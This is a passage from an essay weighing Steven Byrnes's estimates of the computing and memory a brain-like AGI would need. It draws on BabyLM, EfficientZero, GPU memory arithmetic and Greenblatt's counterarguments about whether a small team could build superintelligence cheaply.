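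Byrnes's best example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without an existing sign language to copy after schools brought them together in the late 1970s. But it took many children, and later groups of pupils made the language richer. The estimate of computing over a lifetime covers one learner who inherits a culture, and leaves out the computing that went into creating that culture. A machine could inherit our culture too, so this omission matters only if we expect the machine to start with nothing.

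### Twenty years or several hundred million

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out a puzzling difference between humans and AI in how much computing training takes compared with a year of work. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million, meaning that the computing used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

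Karnofsky's figure is a forecast. At 10^14 FLOP/s, 300 million years of work take about 10^30 FLOP, or 50,000 times GPT-4's training. The ratio of training to running is much lower for existing models. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 9,500 years to read at 50 tokens per second. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computing as producing one, so training the model took as much computing as running it for nearly 30,000 years. The model's size doesn't affect this ratio, because a larger model needs proportionally more computing both to train and to run. Most of the gap between 20 and 30,000 years therefore comes from how much experience each learner needs.

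One explanation is that human lives are too short for the brain to finish learning. Byrnes attributes this argument to Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI. A network with 10^14 parameters should learn from 2 × 10^15 tokens, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. At ten tokens per second, that would take over six million years. Early humans died long before then, so a brain that kept improving for so long would have had no evolutionary advantage.

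Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. He thinks the brain's memory is much smaller than the argument requires, and he points out that people's skills tend to level off, which is hard to explain if the brain has barely begun to learn. The point about memory adds little support, because even his original figure of 10 gigabytes, at 2 bits per parameter, would call for 40 billion parameters and 2,500 years of reading. His stronger argument is that the cortex learns so differently from a language model that the 20-token rule probably doesn't apply to it even roughly.

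Initial training makes a language model more likely to produce whatever words came next in its training text. A person who hears something puzzling usually asks what it means rather than repeating it. People can therefore seek out the information they lack, while a model in training has to take whatever text comes next. This difference could mean that a lot of the model's training is wasted, though nobody has measured how much.

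Evolution may also have done much of the work of learning in advance. A newborn's brain comes with wiring, drives and learning rates that suit the world it will grow up in. Good settings for a learning algorithm take up little space in the genome but can take a great deal of computing to find. Byrnes expects a small team to find them by trial and error.

Those trials would need computing too. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing for experiments rather than for the final training of the models it released. If a team needed 1,000 full-length upbringings to find the right settings, the search would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as GPT-4's training. Anyone who copied the result would need only enough computing for one upbringing.

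### Learning from as little as a child does

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition that tests how much a language model can learn from a human-sized amount of text. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by age 13, or 10 million in a smaller category. Llama 3 learned from roughly 100,000 times the larger limit. In the first round, held in 2023, the best entries scored higher than some models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding, so the entries learned a good deal about how English works but did not learn how to do a job.

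Training a program on less text doesn't necessarily take less computing, because the program can go over the same text again and again. In 2024 the organisers found that entries trained with more computing generally did better. For the 2025 round they limited most entrants to ten passes through the text. Entries with new network designs or training goals tended to do best, and the amount of computing no longer fully explained the scores. This is modest evidence that better methods can make up for some of the missing data without just using more computing.

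Children also see and touch things, which might explain why they need so few words. So far, pictures haven't helped the models much, and no entry in the 2024 category for text and images beat the organisers' own example models. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues had more success that year with the much narrower task of matching words to pictures. They trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with the words he heard. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

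Games provide the clearest example of a program learning as quickly as a person. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, which did better than human testers on a typical Atari game after the equivalent of two hours of play. An earlier program needed about 500 times as much play to get similar results. EfficientZero learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead before each move, so it does more computing per second of play.

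A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimated that the language areas of the cortex use 10^21 to 10^22 operations to learn a language, compared with 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3, and that they need perhaps 100 times less data. He thinks the brain can learn from so little data because its network is very large, and large networks learn more from each example than small ones. A brain can add synapses easily but has little experience to learn from, while AI companies have plenty of text and too little fast memory. If he is right, a machine that learned from as little data as a child would need a great deal of memory.

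### The memory a learner needs

Cannell's estimate of about 1,000 graphics chips for training is based on memory capacity, and a simple calculation gives a similar number. At one byte each, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 H100s. At full speed, those chips could do 10^24 FLOP in a little over nine days, so they would have far more computing power than one learner needs at human speed.

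A single learner would struggle to use it, because each H100 can read its whole memory only about 40 times a second. If each step of thought needed most of the stored values, the system couldn't run much faster than a person, and it would take years to grow up. The chips could instead run 1,000 copies that shared the same memory, so that each value fetched served all of them. Together, the copies could gain 20 years of experience in a week. Such hardware is therefore better suited to learning in parallel, though the same doubts remain about how well that works.

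Another critic, commenting on *Foom & Doom 1*, also disputed that a single graphics card would be enough, starting from the same 100 terabytes. He then assumed one parameter for every 100 synapses, 2 bits per parameter and no other working data, which he called maximally generous. The system would still fill 250 gigabytes, about eight times the memory of an RTX 5090, the successor to the 4090. He also doubted that a network could learn at all with 2-bit parameters. His argument depends on counting synapses, which Byrnes thinks greatly overstates what a brain stores.

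But even on Byrnes's own figures for memory, the single card has too little for standard training, which keeps several extra numbers for every parameter, such as a running average of its recent changes. This typically brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a 4090 can train only about 1.5 billion parameters, which could hold less than 400 megabytes of knowledge at 2 bits each. Learning 10 gigabytes would take 640 gigabytes of memory, or eight H100s. Learning 100 gigabytes, the limit Byrnes now prefers, would take 80 H100s.

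A different learning algorithm might not need the extra numbers, and Byrnes expects researchers to find many ways around a shortage of memory. Slower memory could also hold unlikely ideas, which he thinks a learner seldom has to update. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither comes with a working example. An estimate of ten H100s is therefore more believable than an estimate of one gaming card. Cannell's figure of 1,000 chips could still be right if a good learner needs as many connections as a brain.

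### Whether the first one would be cheap

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the most detailed case against Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He is the commenter who expected that a new method would at first need 1,000 times more computing than a human brain does in a lifetime. He accepts that someone might eventually train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. But he expects that, more than a year earlier, someone with a much bigger cluster will have trained a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

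He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or their equivalent, will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks before a better-funded group builds powerful AI. This is his rough personal view, and he says he might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. He also counts the enormous investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress, because people who expected a sudden leap from a small group didn't predict it. He considers this modest evidence that should about double the odds of the gradual view.

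Greenblatt argues that developers could combine a new method with what language models do well. People learn from one another, but nobody can read the whole internet. He thinks a brain-like system would probably do better if it also used 10^26 FLOP to imitate the best available text. An early version could then be useful long before it learned as efficiently as a person, which would give companies a reason to build it even at great expense.

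Byrnes replied that imitation would get in the way. He expects that a person who was made to repeat automatically what she heard would understand less. He thinks a system that relied on imitation would be no better than a language model. His claim covers only the stage after a new method starts to do things that language models can't. Greenblatt answered that people already learn a great deal from others, whether or not that is called imitation, and that developers need only find some way to use the data. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because Byrnes's example shows only that one crude kind of imitation would do harm.

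They also disagree about when the efficiency would come. Byrnes expects researchers to make the new algorithm fast while it is still a toy that few people notice. He thinks nobody would put up with a year-long training run when they could spend a few months speeding up the program first. He later studied how language models had become more efficient and concluded that their long series of improvements came largely from their dependence on huge amounts of data and computing. He doesn't expect a brain-like system to need as many.

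Another commenter supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at the time, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find a few, build something moderately capable and then take years to find the rest. Someone replied by comparing the brain to a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copied it piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Byrnes agreed that early versions would work badly, but he doesn't expect them to do anything language models can't until the algorithm is almost complete.

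Go gives some idea of how such a development might unfold. Greenblatt noted that one version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go without human examples, went from the level of a strong professional to beyond the best human with just under three times as much training. He thinks this overstates the speed of progress, and estimates that going from a skilled amateur to far beyond any human would take 30 to 300 times more computing. When Byrnes compared language models to the older Go programs and his new method to AlphaGo, Greenblatt pointed out that AlphaGo had needed a vast amount of computing.

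Later Go programs needed much less computing. AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, used thousands of specialised chips in 2017. In 2019 David Wu published KataGo, which learned in the same general way and overtook a leading copy of AlphaZero after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips. Wu estimated that his improvements had cut the computing needed about fiftyfold. But he already knew that the method worked, and every game of Go ends with a clear result. Someone trying to shrink a general learner would have to wait much longer to find out whether each change had helped.
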